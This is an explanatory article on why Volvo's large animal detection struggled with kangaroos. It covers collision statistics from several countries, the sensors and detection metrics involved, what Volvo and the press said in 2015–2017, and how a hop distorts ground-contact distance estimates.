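# Kangaroos, moose and other regional animals as failure cases for animal detection in automated driving

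## Animals on the road and what a car needs to detect them

Animal detection in cars uses on-board sensors and software to find large animals on or near the road, so that the car can warn its driver or brake before hitting one. The Swedish car maker Volvo developed such a function from its earlier systems for pedestrians and cyclists and brought it to market in 2016, after research in Sweden on moose, reindeer and cows. In 2017, Volvo's technical manager in Australia said that the system had trouble with hopping kangaroos. Animals vary more in appearance from country to country than people and cars do, so the episode raises the question of how well categories that engineers chose for one market serve drivers in another.

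### How often cars hit animals

Australian figures come mostly from insurers, each of which counts only its own customers' claims. AAMI's *Aussie Drivers on a collision course with wildlife this winter* (2026) reports more than 24,000 animal claims for 2025, more than 80% of them for kangaroos, and over 4,500 written-off vehicles. NRMA Insurance's *Wildlife collision hotspots* (2026) reports more than 15,000 claims for the same year, 84% of them for kangaroos. NRMA Insurance sells no car policies in Victoria, where the main motoring club, RACV, also insures cars. RACV's *How to avoid kangaroo collisions in Victoria* reports 7,232 kangaroo claims in 2025, up 66.9% since 2021. Together, the three insurers received roughly 39,000 kangaroo claims that year. Including other insurers would raise the total. *Animal collisions push up insurance claims across Australia* (Libatique, 2025) reports that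 RAC Insurance in Western Australia alone received over 5,190 animal claims in 2024, with kangaroos the most common, followed by birds and emus.

That sum leaves out drivers who hit a kangaroo and did not claim. It also depends on drivers knowing what they hit, often in the dark. In a survey for the insurer Youi, published as *Wildlife Witnesses* (2026), 30% of people who had made a claim named at least two animals they might have hit.

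Older, smaller figures for kangaroo collisions in Australia still circulate. In 2015 Volvo Cars cited over 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year, costing more than AU$75 million in insurance claims, and credited the National Roads and Motorists' Association (NRMA), a motoring club. In 2017 press reports credited the club with a lower figure, "more than 16,000" in News Sniffer's copy of the BBC article *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos* and "close to 16,000" in Just Auto's *Saving Skippy*. The BBC article also said kangaroos accounted for 80% of the country's animal collisions. Since 80% of 20,000 is 16,000, the larger number may have covered all animals and the smaller one only kangaroos, but this is a guess, and Volvo's own wording was "kangaroo strikes". The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that the insurer NRMA, a separate organisation from the club, had more than 9,000 reported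 kangaroo collisions in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory in 2014. The 16,000 and 20,000 figures are both well below what three insurers recorded in 2025, so neither should be used as a current total.

State Farm, a large insurer that extrapolates from its own claims to the whole industry, is the usual source for US figures. CollisionWeek's *State Farm Paid $1.9 Billion in Animal Collision Claims* (2026) gives its latest estimate of more than 1.6 million animal claims from July 2025 to June 2026, or odds of 1 in 145 that a driver would strike an animal in that year. State Farm (2025) estimated 1.7 million claims for the previous twelve months, more than 1.1 million of them involving deer. The company's data also include damage from rodents chewing through the wiring of parked cars.

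Police and highway records give much lower counts than insurers' estimates. State Farm estimated about 126,000 animal claims in Michigan in the year to June 2025, while Michigan Traffic Crash Facts lists 58,324 vehicle-deer crashes that motorists reported in 2024. Part of the gap arises because State Farm's figure includes all animals. If Michigan matched the national pattern, about two-thirds of its claims, or some 82,000, would involve deer. The rest of the gap probably comes from drivers who called their insurer but never reported a crash, though the two counts also cover different twelve-month periods. Wisconsin's Department of Transportation counted 17,795 deer crashes in 2025, but this is a state count like Michigan's and is not comparable with an insurer's estimate.

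Sweden has the most systematic count of wildlife collisions, because drivers there must by law tell the police if they hit a moose, roe deer, wild boar or one of several other species, even if the animal seems unhurt. Drivers reported just over 72,000 wildlife collisions in 2025, according to Norra Halland's *Här är djuren bakom flest olyckor i Kungsbacka*. Dagens PS's *Älgolyckorna dubbleras nu i september och oktober* (2026) puts moose collisions at about 6,000 a year. They rose from 3,491 in January to September 2025 to 4,339 in the same months of 2026, in the county figures compiled by Dagens PS's *Kraftig ökning av viltolyckor* (2026). The register only includes collisions in which the vehicle touches the animal, so it omits a driver who swerves around a moose and hits a tree, and roughly 15% of wildlife collisions go unregistered (Neumann, Ericsson and Seiler, *Älg och trafik*, 2019).

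Statistics Norway's *Non-harvest mortality of cervids* (the deer family, including moose) records that vehicles killed 997 moose and trains killed 331 in 2025–26. It does not include moose that survived a collision. SINTEF researchers mapped the Norwegian data for *When fences aren't enough* and found it scattered across many organisations, without common standards and only partly shared. Landbruksdirektoratet's *Samfunnsøkonomisk analyse av dyrepåkjørsler* (2026) estimates the national cost of animal collisions at about NOK 1.5 billion a year, with large uncertainty.

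Moose collisions are less common than deer collisions but more likely to be fatal. In Sweden, roe deer account for nearly three in four of the animals drivers hit, but moose collisions kill about five car occupants a year, roughly one for every 1,200 moose collisions. Michigan's deer crashes killed 14 people in 2024, seven of them motorcyclists. Excluding the motorcyclists, that is one death for every 8,300 crashes. The sevenfold gap is rough because the numbers are small and the reporting rules differ, but it partly explains why a Swedish car maker would begin with moose. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counts 210 US deaths in crashes that began with an animal strike. In 63% of them, the impact with the animal was the most harmful event; the others include rollovers and collisions with trees or other vehicles. The federal database does not record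 the species, so the institute relies on a review of 147 fatal crashes from 2000 to 2002, in which 77% of the animals were deer.

### From sensor to brake

To brake for an animal, a car must sense the road ahead, detect that something is there, and assign it to an object class, which is a category such as pedestrian or large animal that the engineers fixed in advance. It must also estimate the object's distance and motion, decide whether a collision is likely, and then warn the driver or brake. Some designs merge these steps or run them in parallel.

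*Man or Moose?* (Schmitz, 2016) describes Volvo's commercial system, drawing on an account from company spokesman Jim Nichols. Radar senses an object, and a camera identifies it with the help of a database of thousands of images of pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. If a large animal is in the car's path, the system warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does nothing. Nichols said the braking is basically the same for a person, a bicycle or an animal, so recognizing the animal was the new part in 2016.

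The argument for automating animal detection is mainly about speed. Volvo put the computer's reaction time at 0.05 seconds and a human's at about 1.2. At 100 km/h, a car covers 1.4 metres in the first interval and 33 metres in the second. But Volvo measures from "when the object is detected", which leaves out the time needed to notice the animal, classify it and estimate its distance. On a dark road or with an unfamiliar animal, that extra time can cancel the whole advantage.

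An error at one step also affects later steps. The car may not brake at all if the software never assigns a kangaroo to a class, and it may brake too late if the software classifies the kangaroo correctly but places it 20 metres too far away. The two failures look alike to the driver, but an engineer would fix the first with more and better example images and the second with another way of measuring distance.

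### What the sensors measure

A camera measures how much light arrives from each direction, usually in colour. It gives the finest detail of any common car sensor, so it is normally the sensor used for recognition. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from the picture. At night, the camera depends on headlights or other light.

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. The waves travel at the speed of light, so an echo that returns after 0.4 millionths of a second comes from an object 60 metres away. A shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar works in darkness and most weather, but it gives only a coarse outline, and an animal walking straight across the road produces almost the same frequency shift as a fence post. This is consistent with Volvo's 2015 design, in which the radar detected the object and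 the camera worked out which way it was moving.

Lidar does the same timing with pulses of laser light. Its narrow beam lets it measure the distance to thousands of separate points and build a three-dimensional outline of anything on the road, by day or night. Fog, spray and heavy rain scatter the light, and dark fur reflects less of it than a pale surface does.

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that objects give off according to their temperature. A warm animal stands out against cold ground without any lighting, so the sensor is attractive for night driving and for roadside systems that warn passing traffic. Like an ordinary camera, it has difficulty with distance. On a hot afternoon, an animal and the asphalt behind it can look nearly the same.

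Many cars combine two or more of these sensors, a practice engineers call sensor fusion. Radar measures the distance to an animal, the camera classifies it, and the software has to match both results to the same animal.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector is software that finds objects in sensor data and gives each one a position and an object class. Nearly all current detectors learn from training data, which consists of images in which people have drawn a box around each animal and labeled it. During training, a program adjusts the detector until its boxes and labels match the human ones as closely as possible. On the road, the detector relies on what it learned from those images, so it may do badly on an animal they did not contain.

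Researchers test a detector on labelled images that were not used to train it. A detection counts as correct if the class is right and the detector's box overlaps the box drawn by a person by at least a set amount, commonly half. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection where there is no animal is a false positive, and an animal that the detector fails to find is a miss.

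Suppose the test images contain 10 kangaroos, and the detector reports 10, of which 8 are real and 2 are bushes. It has found 8 of the 10 animals, so its recall is 80%. Of its 10 reports 8 were right, so its precision is also 80%. The two scores match here only because the numbers of misses and false positives happen to be equal. They usually pull against each other, because a detector attaches a confidence to each report and the engineer chooses how much confidence to demand:

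| Confidence demanded | Reports | Real animals found | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 6 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Medium | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Low | 15 | 9 | 6 | 90% | 60% |

Average precision condenses this trade-off into one score. Testers rank all the reports from most to least confident and record the precision each time another real animal appears in the list. They count zero for any animal that never appears, then average over all the animals. If the first six reports in the example are real, and the seventh, eighth and ninth real animals are at places 8, 10 and 15, the precisions are 1 (six times), 7/8, 8/10 and 9/15, plus a zero for the kangaroo that the detector never found. The average is about 83%. Published tests vary the calculation slightly. Many also average the result over several object classes, so the mean can be high even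 when the detector does badly on one species.

Average precision is measured on test sets full of animals, but roads are mostly empty of them. On State Farm's odds, a typical American driver would hit an animal once every 145 years. If a braking system braked for a nonexistent animal once per driver per year, it would brake needlessly 145 times for every strike it had a chance to prevent. The number of false positives per thousand kilometres therefore matters at least as much as average precision on a benchmark.

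### Driver assistance and automated driving

How serious it is to miss an animal depends on whether a human or the system is driving. Driver assistance warns or brakes while a human stays responsible for the driving. It includes automatic emergency braking, even though the car brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. Automated driving systems do the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions such as a particular type of road. The engineering body SAE International makes the same distinction in its scale of levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2 a human drives with support, and from level 3 the system drives while it is switched on.

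If a driver assistance system misses an animal, the driver is about as safe as in an older car, provided they have not come to rely on the system and stopped watching the roadside. A false positive is more noticeable, because the car brakes hard for no reason with traffic behind it. Engineers therefore have reason to require high confidence before the car brakes, even if the system misses more animals. An automated car has no attentive driver to notice the animals its detector misses, so its engineers cannot accept as many missed detections.

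Volvo presented its animal detection function as driver assistance from the start. Its safety engineer Martin Magnusson said in 2015 that the technology was "not designed to take responsibility away from drivers". The BBC article of 2017 opened with Volvo's "self-driving technology", but the function it described was on the S90 and XC90, which people were buying and driving themselves.

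## What Volvo built and what it said about kangaroos

### Early plans, 2012 and 2013

Volvo's work on animal detection began several years before the S90. Jim Nichols, the spokesman who explained the system in *Man or Moose?*, said in 2016 that the company had been "talking about large-animal detection since 2011". A 2012 Volvo Cars photo caption described a prototype that combined radar with an infrared camera to find objects in the dark. The development team was filming moose, red deer, fallow deer and horses, all of which live in Sweden, and using the recordings of their behaviour to test and improve the sensors.

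In February 2013 Hakan Abrahamsson, a vehicle line director at Volvo, visited Adelaide for the launch of the V40 hatchback. He told GoAuto (*Volvo readying roo recognition*, 2013) that the system would "of course" be able to detect kangaroos. He said the job was "mapping what they look like and calibrating the system to tell the difference". His account implies that kangaroos differ from moose only in appearance, and none of his quoted remarks is about how they move.

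According to the same article, Volvo intended the prototype for highway speeds of 100 to 110 km/h, whereas its pedestrian detection was meant mainly for cities. The infrared camera could detect an animal up to 30 metres away, and if the car could not avoid a collision, it would brake to below 80 km/h before the impact. At 100 km/h a car covers 30 metres in about 1.1 seconds, and a hard stop takes more than 40 metres even on a dry road. The system could therefore make a collision less severe, but it could not stop the car short of an animal standing in its lane.

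Martin Magnusson, the safety engineer who also spoke for Volvo in 2015, was more cautious in CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*. The article is undated, but the interview probably took place around mid-2013, since Magnusson expected a launch within three years and the writer took that to mean before mid-2016. Magnusson said the first version would concentrate on larger animals such as moose and cows, which cause the worst injuries, and that kangaroos would be left for a later version. He thought it better to introduce a system early than to wait until it worked completely.

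Magnusson described more difficulties with kangaroos than Abrahamsson had. He said Volvo needed to record the animal's shape, "and perhaps the baby as well", and could only do so in Australia, where kangaroos live in their natural surroundings. Pedestrians "keep on the surface", he said, but the image processing would also have to allow for an animal that hops. He counted this among his team's hardest tasks but called it "achievable, of course". A Volvo engineer had named hopping as a difficulty in the Australian motoring press about four years before the company's remarks on it became world news.

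CarAdvice also asked whether it was inefficient to program the car for possibly dozens of separate animals. Magnusson replied that the car should identify an object before it brakes, because a shape beside the road could be a pedestrian or a flying plastic bag. This policy reduces false positives, but the car will probably not brake for an animal that resembles nothing in its training images, so Volvo may need to film local animals in each new market.

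By the time of this interview, Volvo had decided against infrared. Magnusson cited its cost and said it became less accurate in heavy rain and when people wore thick clothing. The production system used radar and a light-sensitive camera instead, so it depended on the headlights at night.

### Tidbinbilla and the S90, 2015 and 2016

On 30 October 2015 Volvo Cars announced its first kangaroo research in Australia. A team of safety experts had travelled that week to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to film kangaroos at the roadside. Volvo Cars said it would use the film to develop "the first ever kangaroo detection and collision avoidance system", which would brake automatically at highway speeds. Magnusson said kangaroos were smaller and more erratic than the moose, reindeer and cows Volvo had studied in Sweden, so the team had to calibrate its technology on real kangaroos. He was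 confident it could do so.

The 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year that Volvo cited in this announcement may come from an old count. CarAdvice had used almost the same figure about two years earlier and said it referred to insurance claims lodged in 2009. If Volvo used the same source, its figure was already six years old when published, which may be another reason it differs from the 16,000 in the 2017 press reports.

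On 2 December 2015, about five weeks after the Tidbinbilla announcement, Volvo Cars presented the S90. In the press release, Volvo called large animal detection a "world-first" addition to City Safety, its family of collision warning and automatic braking functions, and said it could detect "large animals such as elk, horses or moose, night or day". The release appeared on Volvo's British press site, and elk and moose are the same animal in British English, so the list may name only two kinds of animal. It does not include kangaroos. Volvo could hardly have turned film from late October into a finished function by then, and Magnusson had already said that the first version would not include them.

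The S90 went on sale in 2016 with the function as standard equipment, and Volvo also offered it on the XC90, a large SUV. Volvo's caption to a picture of the car, *Exterior Large Animal Detection Volvo S90 1*, limits the claim further, to detecting large animals that were standing on the road or crossing it slowly with their side towards the car.

### "In Australia, it's kangaroo"

Shortly before the launch, Nichols gave Cars.com an account that does not fit with the others. He said the function addressed a worldwide problem and that Volvo had "adapted" it "to each market". In the United States it was primarily for deer and elk (here the wapiti, a large North American deer), and "in Australia, it's kangaroo". The reporter, Matt Schmitz, then listed kangaroos, in his own words, among the animals Volvo had designed the system for.

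Taken literally, Nichols's statement meant that an S90 in Australia would recognise kangaroos in 2016. Magnusson had said around 2013 that the first version would not recognise them, and in June 2017 David Pickett, technical manager of Volvo's Australian company, described identifying kangaroos as work still to be done. Abrahamsson's "of course" in 2013 seems closer to Nichols's statement, but he was talking about a future product and gave no date.

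Nichols was probably describing Volvo's plan for which animal to detect in each country as if the company had already carried it out. He managed product and technology communications and was explaining an American launch to American readers. Magnusson and Pickett had technical jobs and were talking specifically about kangaroos, so their statements deserve more weight. Volvo may have sold cars in Australia with some kangaroo images in the database, and Pickett's team may have been trying to improve on them, but nothing Volvo published at the time describes such a version.

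Volvo Cars' *Detection of obstacles with City Safety*, in a 2018 manual for Malaysia, describes the best examples of a large animal as "standing still or walking slowly and with clear body outline", nearly the same wording as in the general English manual. This is only weak evidence against Nichols, because Volvo could have adapted the software for a country without changing the text. But a driver who relied on the manual would have found no sign of a local version.

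### What the owner's manual ruled out

In a 2018 edition of its manual, *Detecting obstacles with City Safety*, Volvo Cars says that Large Animal Detection can "in some cases" alert the driver and help with braking. The function needs the clearest possible view of the animal's outline. It has to see the animal "straight from the side in combination with normal movements for that animal", and it will not detect an animal if part of the body is out of the camera's view. The manual gives moose and horses as examples of large animals, followed by "etc."

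A warning box then lists cases in which the system "cannot see" a large animal. The manual has similar boxes for pedestrians and cyclists, and the limits for animals are clearly tighter than those for people on foot:

| Situation | Pedestrian | Large animal |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden | Not detected | Not detected |
| Facing towards or away from the car | No limit listed | Not detected |
| Running or moving fast | No limit listed | Not detected |
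| Poor contrast with the background | Late reaction or none | Late reaction or none |
| In the dark | Detectable if the headlights reach the person | Detectable if the headlights reach the animal |
| Too small | Under 80 cm tall | "Smaller animals such as cats and dogs", with no height given |

Volvo warned drivers about running animals and animals facing the car, but gave no such warning for people. It introduces each list with "for example", so the omission does not guarantee that the car will detect a running pedestrian.

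The line about running animals applies to every species. A kangaroo hopping across the road in front of an S90 was therefore outside the product's stated limits, regardless of any question of distance, and so was a running moose or deer. Volvo's launch caption already described the animals as "slowly moving", so the company did not add the limit after the trouble in Australia.

These limits exclude some of the situations where a driver most needs help. On a straight road, a driver can often see an animal standing broadside in the lane from a distance, at least in daylight. An animal that bolts from the verge leaves the driver very little time, so a computer's faster reaction would help most there. The manual excludes a bolting animal because of its speed, and perhaps also because undergrowth hides part of its body until the last moment.

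A kangaroo standing side-on in the headlights, fully visible and against a contrasting background, meets every condition in the manual except possibly the one on size. Volvo gave no minimum height for animals, so it is unclear whether a kangaroo counts as large. Whether the S90 would brake for it depended on the images in Volvo's database, or on whether the software would mistake the kangaroo for an animal it could recognize. Nobody at Volvo said publicly what happened in this case, although it is the simplest one to test.

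Volvo Cars later revised the manual to require a clear view of the animal's outline for "good" rather than "optimal" performance, but kept every exclusion for animals. According to a footnote in the revised manual, the function "is not available on all markets". The footnote applies to City Safety as a whole and names no countries, so it is unclear from this whether Australian cars had animal detection.

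### What Volvo's managers said in 2017

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) published an interview with Pickett on 24 June 2017. CGTN's *Kangaroos pose a unique problem to driverless cars in Australia*, which reproduces a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, has some of the longest quotations from it. Pickett said that Volvo had been trying to solve the problem for 18 months. He said a kangaroo in mid-hop "actually looks like it's further away" and then seems nearer when it lands. A camera that judges distance by where an animal meets the road can make this error.

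Pickett also talked about recognition, which most headlines ignored. "First we have to start identifying the 'roo'," he said. Volvo recognises people by the way they walk, since their height and clothing vary. A kangaroo's shape changes depending on whether it is sitting, standing or moving. A better distance estimate would therefore solve only one of the two problems he described. According to Xinhua, he did not expect the problem to delay driverless cars, though Volvo would have to solve it before they arrived.

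Kevin McCann, managing director of Volvo's Australian company, answered questions from the Guardian, which ran its story on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Volvo’s self-driving car technology meets formidable foe in Australia’s kangaroo* (2017) quotes him as saying "a driverless car does not yet exist" and that kangaroo recognition was part of developing one. He expected a solution by 2020. ITS International, a trade magazine, paraphrased him slightly differently, as saying kangaroos would pose no problem by the time Volvo's driverless cars became available in 2020. In 2015 he had linked the same research to another goal for 2020, that nobody should die or be seriously injured in a new Volvo.

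Neither man gave any numbers, and a search of press reports and Volvo's own pages found no test data behind the remarks. Judging how serious the problem was would require knowing how many kangaroos the cars encountered, how many they recognised, how large the distance errors were and how long they lasted. An error of two metres for a fifth of a second might make no difference to the braking, while an error of 20 metres could delay it until too late. Pickett's description is good evidence that his team saw the distance estimate change as the animals hopped, but not of how often a car would have braked too late as a result.

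It is also unclear which software the team was testing. Volvo did not claim that the product on sale could detect fast-moving animals, so the team was presumably testing a development version, whose faults are weak evidence about the cars Volvo was selling.

Accounts of how long the tests lasted differ too. In 2015 Volvo described a single week of research at Tidbinbilla. The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017) presented Pickett's 18 months as time spent studying kangaroos at the reserve, and Xinhua reported almost two years of testing there. Pickett's figure roughly matches the time since the filming in October 2015, so it probably covers the whole project, including office work on the recordings. The team may have returned to the reserve, but Volvo announced only one visit. A later article by the insurer Allianz, *The future is autonomous*, dates the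 visit to 2017 instead of 2015.

### What the press added

Many reports said that Volvo's self-driving cars could not cope with kangaroos. This idea came partly from the setting of the interview, which was part of an ABC report on driverless cars in general. The ABC also interviewed Rita Excell of the Australian Driverless Vehicle Initiative about unsealed roads, unmarked highways and very long trucks. By 1 July the Guardian had published a story about Volvo's "self-driving cars", and a day later *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* (Gilboy, 2017) reported "a critical flaw" in their routines for avoiding threats.

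Press coverage probably merged two separate Volvo projects, automated driving and kangaroo detection. *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reports that Volvo had been testing XC90s with automated driving in Australia since late 2015, the same period as the filming at Tidbinbilla. Just Auto placed these "autonomous drive prototypes" inside the reserve. But Just Auto also wrote that the kangaroo technology had evolved from City Safety, and Volvo's 2015 announcement mentions no automated cars at Tidbinbilla. It describes a car with a driver at the wheel, which warns the driver before it brakes.

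Some reporters distinguished driver assistance from automated driving. CarShowroom, an Australian car site, says in *Kangaroos Continue To Confuse Volvo* (2017) that Volvo's driver-assistance systems had trouble with kangaroos, and that the problem would matter later for automated driving. This is the more accurate account of what Volvo had on sale.

Journalists who wrote "self-driving" were wrong about the product, but Volvo's own publicity had encouraged the mistake. Its S90 release of December 2015 introduced large animal detection alongside Pilot Assist, which helps the driver steer within the lane at up to about 130 km/h, and called Pilot Assist "another step towards full autonomous drive". McCann later connected kangaroo recognition to driverless cars himself. Smithsonian Magazine's *Will Driverless Cars Mean Less Roadkill?* had already presented the company's hopes of reducing moose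 collisions as part of its plan to have 100 automated cars on the road by 2017.

Reports that the cars could not detect kangaroos went further than Pickett's quoted words. The World Economic Forum wrote that Volvo "still hasn't been able to develop a reliable way to detect kangaroos", which is a fair summary of an unfinished project but is easily read to mean that the cars never noticed the animals. Pickett's description suggests that they did at least sometimes, because a system must find a kangaroo in the picture before it can place it too far away. His remark about identifying the animal also points to a weakness in recognition, so the failure may have been partial or intermittent.

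SiliconANGLE wrote that the system had no problems with deer or caribou, and Xinhua wrote that Volvo had not met the difficulty with other animals around the world. Those statements may be true of the distance error, but as claims about detection in general they conflict with the manual, in which Volvo told owners that the car could not detect any large animal that was running, or that faced towards or away from it. These reports gave no test results for moose or deer either, so no published measurements supported either side of the popular contrast between a system that worked on moose and one that failed on kangaroos.

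Gilboy explained the contrast by writing that moose stay fairly level as they move, and that this "hid the weakness" of judging an animal's distance from where it appears to stand. The inference is plausible, but he quotes nobody at Volvo to support it. Magnusson's interview of about 2013 counts against part of it, because he already knew that jumping would complicate the image processing. He may not have foreseen the particular distance error that Pickett described, but Volvo's engineers went to Australia expecting hopping to be difficult.

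Many of the articles repeated that the cars use the ground as a reference point for distance. Those that quote Pickett directly give this statement in the reporter's words. FleetOwner's *Kangaroos, road chaos challenge driverless technology* (2017) attributes it to him, but calls him Bob Pickett, certification and engineering manager, while other reports call him David Pickett, technical manager. FleetOwner also wrote that the system places a kangaroo nearer than its true position when it lands. Other outlets quote Pickett as saying only that the animal then looks closer than it did in the air, which would be true even if the estimate on landing were correct.

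The Truth About Cars stated that the system measures distance by radar, and later that it uses the ground. Radar can measure distance without the ground, so the two statements need reconciling. Volvo's published descriptions do not explain how the system combined its estimates, and the 2015 release does not name the sensor that supplies the distance. Allianz left distance out of its explanation and blamed the kangaroo's sudden changes of direction, then quoted Pickett on the hop.

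### After 2017

Pickett discussed the subject again in an April 2024 interview with the technology site Ars Technica. *Completely irrational animals* (Rob, 2024), a post on a conservation technology forum, takes its title from Pickett's description of kangaroos. Jalopnik's *Kangaroos Are Just Too Erratic For Car Safety Systems To Detect* draws on the same interview and adds that the 2015 team spent a week driving winding roads at Tidbinbilla and watching how the system coped, which matches the week given in Volvo's original announcement. Saab, another Swedish car maker, had also worked on preventing kangaroo collisions before it went out of business.

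Volvo was not conceding defeat in 2017, when McCann promised a solution by 2020 and Pickett also expected one. Jalopnik's writer nevertheless concluded that car makers had "given up" and that Volvo "was forced to admit defeat in 2017". The search found no Volvo statement that the project had ended. It also found no announcement, between McCann's forecast and the company's Large Animal Alert of 2026, that kangaroo detection had gone on sale. The 2020 date passed without a reported product, which suggests that the work slowed or stopped but does not show when or why.

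Volvo continued to warn Australian drivers about the limits of animal detection. In the Australian manual for the EX30, a small electric car, *Detection of surroundings and traffic* lists the size and speed of animals among the things that limit what the car can detect. In 2015, Magnusson had described kangaroos as smaller and faster than moose, reindeer and cows.

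## How distance is measured and what a hop does to it

Pickett's remark that a kangaroo in mid-hop looks further away matches an error that follows from simple geometry. Software that estimates distance from a single camera must combine the image with other information, usually the camera's height above the road or the object's real size. A kangaroo can cause errors in both methods, but leaving the ground affects only the one that uses the camera's height.

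### Ranging from the point of contact

Ground-contact ranging starts from the place where an object appears to touch the road. Suppose a camera sits at height H above a flat road and points straight ahead. An animal's feet are then H metres below the camera and Z metres in front of it, so the line of sight to them slopes down by H/Z. The lens turns this slope into a position in the picture, and the feet appear

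y = f × H / Z

pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels. The engineers know f and H, and the software can read y from the picture, so it solves for the distance:

Z = f × H / y

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.4 metres up, an animal's feet appear 35 pixels below the horizon at 40 metres and only 17.5 pixels below it at 80. A one-pixel error therefore shifts the distance estimate by about a metre at 40 metres but by four or five at 80. *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), a survey, gives the general rule that the error grows with the square of the distance. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua worked out such limits for an early cruise control system that followed other vehicles, and tried the system on a test car.

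Now lift the feet to a height h above the road. They are only H − h below the camera, so they appear higher in the picture, at y = f × (H − h) / Z. The software still divides by this y as if the feet were on the road, and its estimate becomes

Z × H / (H − h)

For a camera at 1.4 metres and feet 0.4 metres off the ground, the estimated distance is 1.4 / 1.0 times the true distance. If the animal is 40 metres away, its feet appear 25 pixels below the horizon instead of 35, and the software places it at 56 metres. At 100 km/h, the estimated time to collision is 2.0 seconds instead of 1.4. When the animal lands, h returns to zero and the estimate falls back to the true distance, as Pickett described.

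The overestimate is 40% at any distance, because the factor doesn't depend on Z. A higher camera reduces it. At 2.5 metres, roughly the height of a truck's windscreen, the same hop adds 19%. If the feet rise as high as the camera, they appear at the horizon and the formula gives no finite distance. Ulurak and Kıraç (2026), in *MonoMIP*, derive the same relation for driving scenes in general. For a camera at 1.65 metres, they calculate that the distance to a point half a metre above the road and 30 metres away is overestimated by about 13 metres.

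The error does not depend on hopping. A moose standing on a bank 0.4 metres above the road would also appear to be 56 metres away, as would a deer on level ground if grass hid the lowest 0.4 metres of its legs. A moose in a ditch 0.4 metres deep would appear too close, at 31 metres. Gilboy's explanation, that Volvo missed the weakness because moose stay level as they move, therefore holds only for moose on the road itself with their feet in view. A kangaroo differs in that its error comes and goes several times within a second or two.

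### How long a kangaroo is in the air

The 0.4 metres in the example is an assumption, and biomechanics research suggests that it is high for a steady hop. In *Energetics and biomechanics of locomotion by red kangaroos (Macropus rufus)*, Kram and Dawson (1998) filmed three females of 16 to 23 kg over 22 runs at 4.3 to 9.7 metres per second. They timed each hop and how long the feet were on the ground. From their fitted equations, a kangaroo spends about 0.3 seconds in the air per hop at any of these speeds, or 65% to 75% of the hop. A body that lands 0.3 seconds after leaving the ground rises about 0.11 metres.

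This arithmetic is rough because individual runs scatter widely around the fitted curves. It estimates how far the body rises, but the feet may rise more if the animal folds its legs, and Kram and Dawson did not report foot height. Larger kangaroos may also stay in the air longer. Thornton, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Postural adaptations may contribute to the unique locomotor energetics*, recorded 16 red and grey kangaroos and found that the heavier ones took longer strides and fewer of them per second. Their heaviest animal weighed 27 kg, while a big male can weigh up to 80 kg.

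A single leap can go far higher than a steady hop. In *The mechanics of jumping versus steady hopping in yellow-footed rock wallabies*, the wallabies, small relatives of kangaroos, jumped onto a ledge 1.0 metre high, about three times their hip height. An animal 40 metres away with its feet a metre off the ground would be measured as 140 metres away. A kangaroo's jump over a roadside fence may be more like that leap than like a steady hop.

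The car also moves during the hop. The table shows a car travelling at 100 km/h during one hop that begins 40 metres ahead and lasts 0.3 seconds. The animal's feet rise in an even arc to a peak of either 0.4 or 0.1 metres.

| Time since take-off | True distance | Estimate, feet peak at 0.4 m | Estimate, feet peak at 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40.0 m | 40.0 m | 40.0 m |
| 0.075 s | 37.9 m | 48.3 m | 40.1 m |
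| 0.15 s | 35.8 m | 50.2 m | 38.6 m |
| 0.225 s | 33.8 m | 43.0 m | 35.7 m |
| 0.3 s | 31.7 m | 31.7 m | 31.7 m |

With the higher hop, the animal seems to retreat 10 metres and then rush 18 metres towards the car in 0.15 seconds, a closing speed of about 440 km/h. Software that checks whether movements are plausible would reject such readings and might discard the animal too. With the lower hop, the estimated distance only holds steady for a moment and then catches up with the true distance. At this speed the feet must rise about 0.15 metres before the animal appears further away in mid-hop than at take-off. Pickett's team may have seen higher hops than Kram and Dawson's figures imply, or may have watched from a slower or stationary car, where even a small hop increases the estimated distance.

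### Ranging from size

Size-based ranging ignores the road. If an animal is S metres tall and appears s pixels tall in the picture, its distance is

Z = f × S / s

An animal 1.2 metres tall and 40 metres away appears 30 pixels tall with the same lens. If the software assumes a height of 1.8 metres, it calculates a distance of 60 metres. If it assumes 1.2 metres for a 1.8-metre animal at the same 40 metres, it calculates 27 metres and may brake too early.

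This formula has a long history in driver assistance. An application published by the European Patent Office lists earlier patents, including one that assumes a known vehicle width and another that uses a look-up table to convert a row of the picture into distance. *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from one picture still rely on the formula when they calculate distance geometrically. The picture does not contain an object's real size, so a detector has to infer it from what is typical of the object's class.

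Because of this link between size and class, the choice of animals affects distance estimates as well as recognition. Suppose a detector has one class for large animals and has learned its typical size from moose and horses. It could put a kangaroo in that class, which would appear correct, and then estimate that the kangaroo is 50% farther away than it really is. A detector trained on local species would avoid this error if its training data included their real sizes.

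A hop raises the head and feet together, so being off the ground does not change a distance estimate based on the animal's height. But a kangaroo's height changes as it crouches and stretches, so the software may calculate a different distance when only the posture has changed.

Zhang and colleagues found a smaller error that remains even when the software has an object's exact size. The nearest part of an object determines how tall it appears, so the formula gives the distance to that part, not to the object's centre. They correct for this by adding half the object's depth along the line of sight, which would be perhaps 20 centimetres for a kangaroo side-on to the car and more than a metre for a moose facing it. The correction improves scores on benchmarks that measure to the centre, but the car would hit the nearest part, so a braking system may be better off without it.

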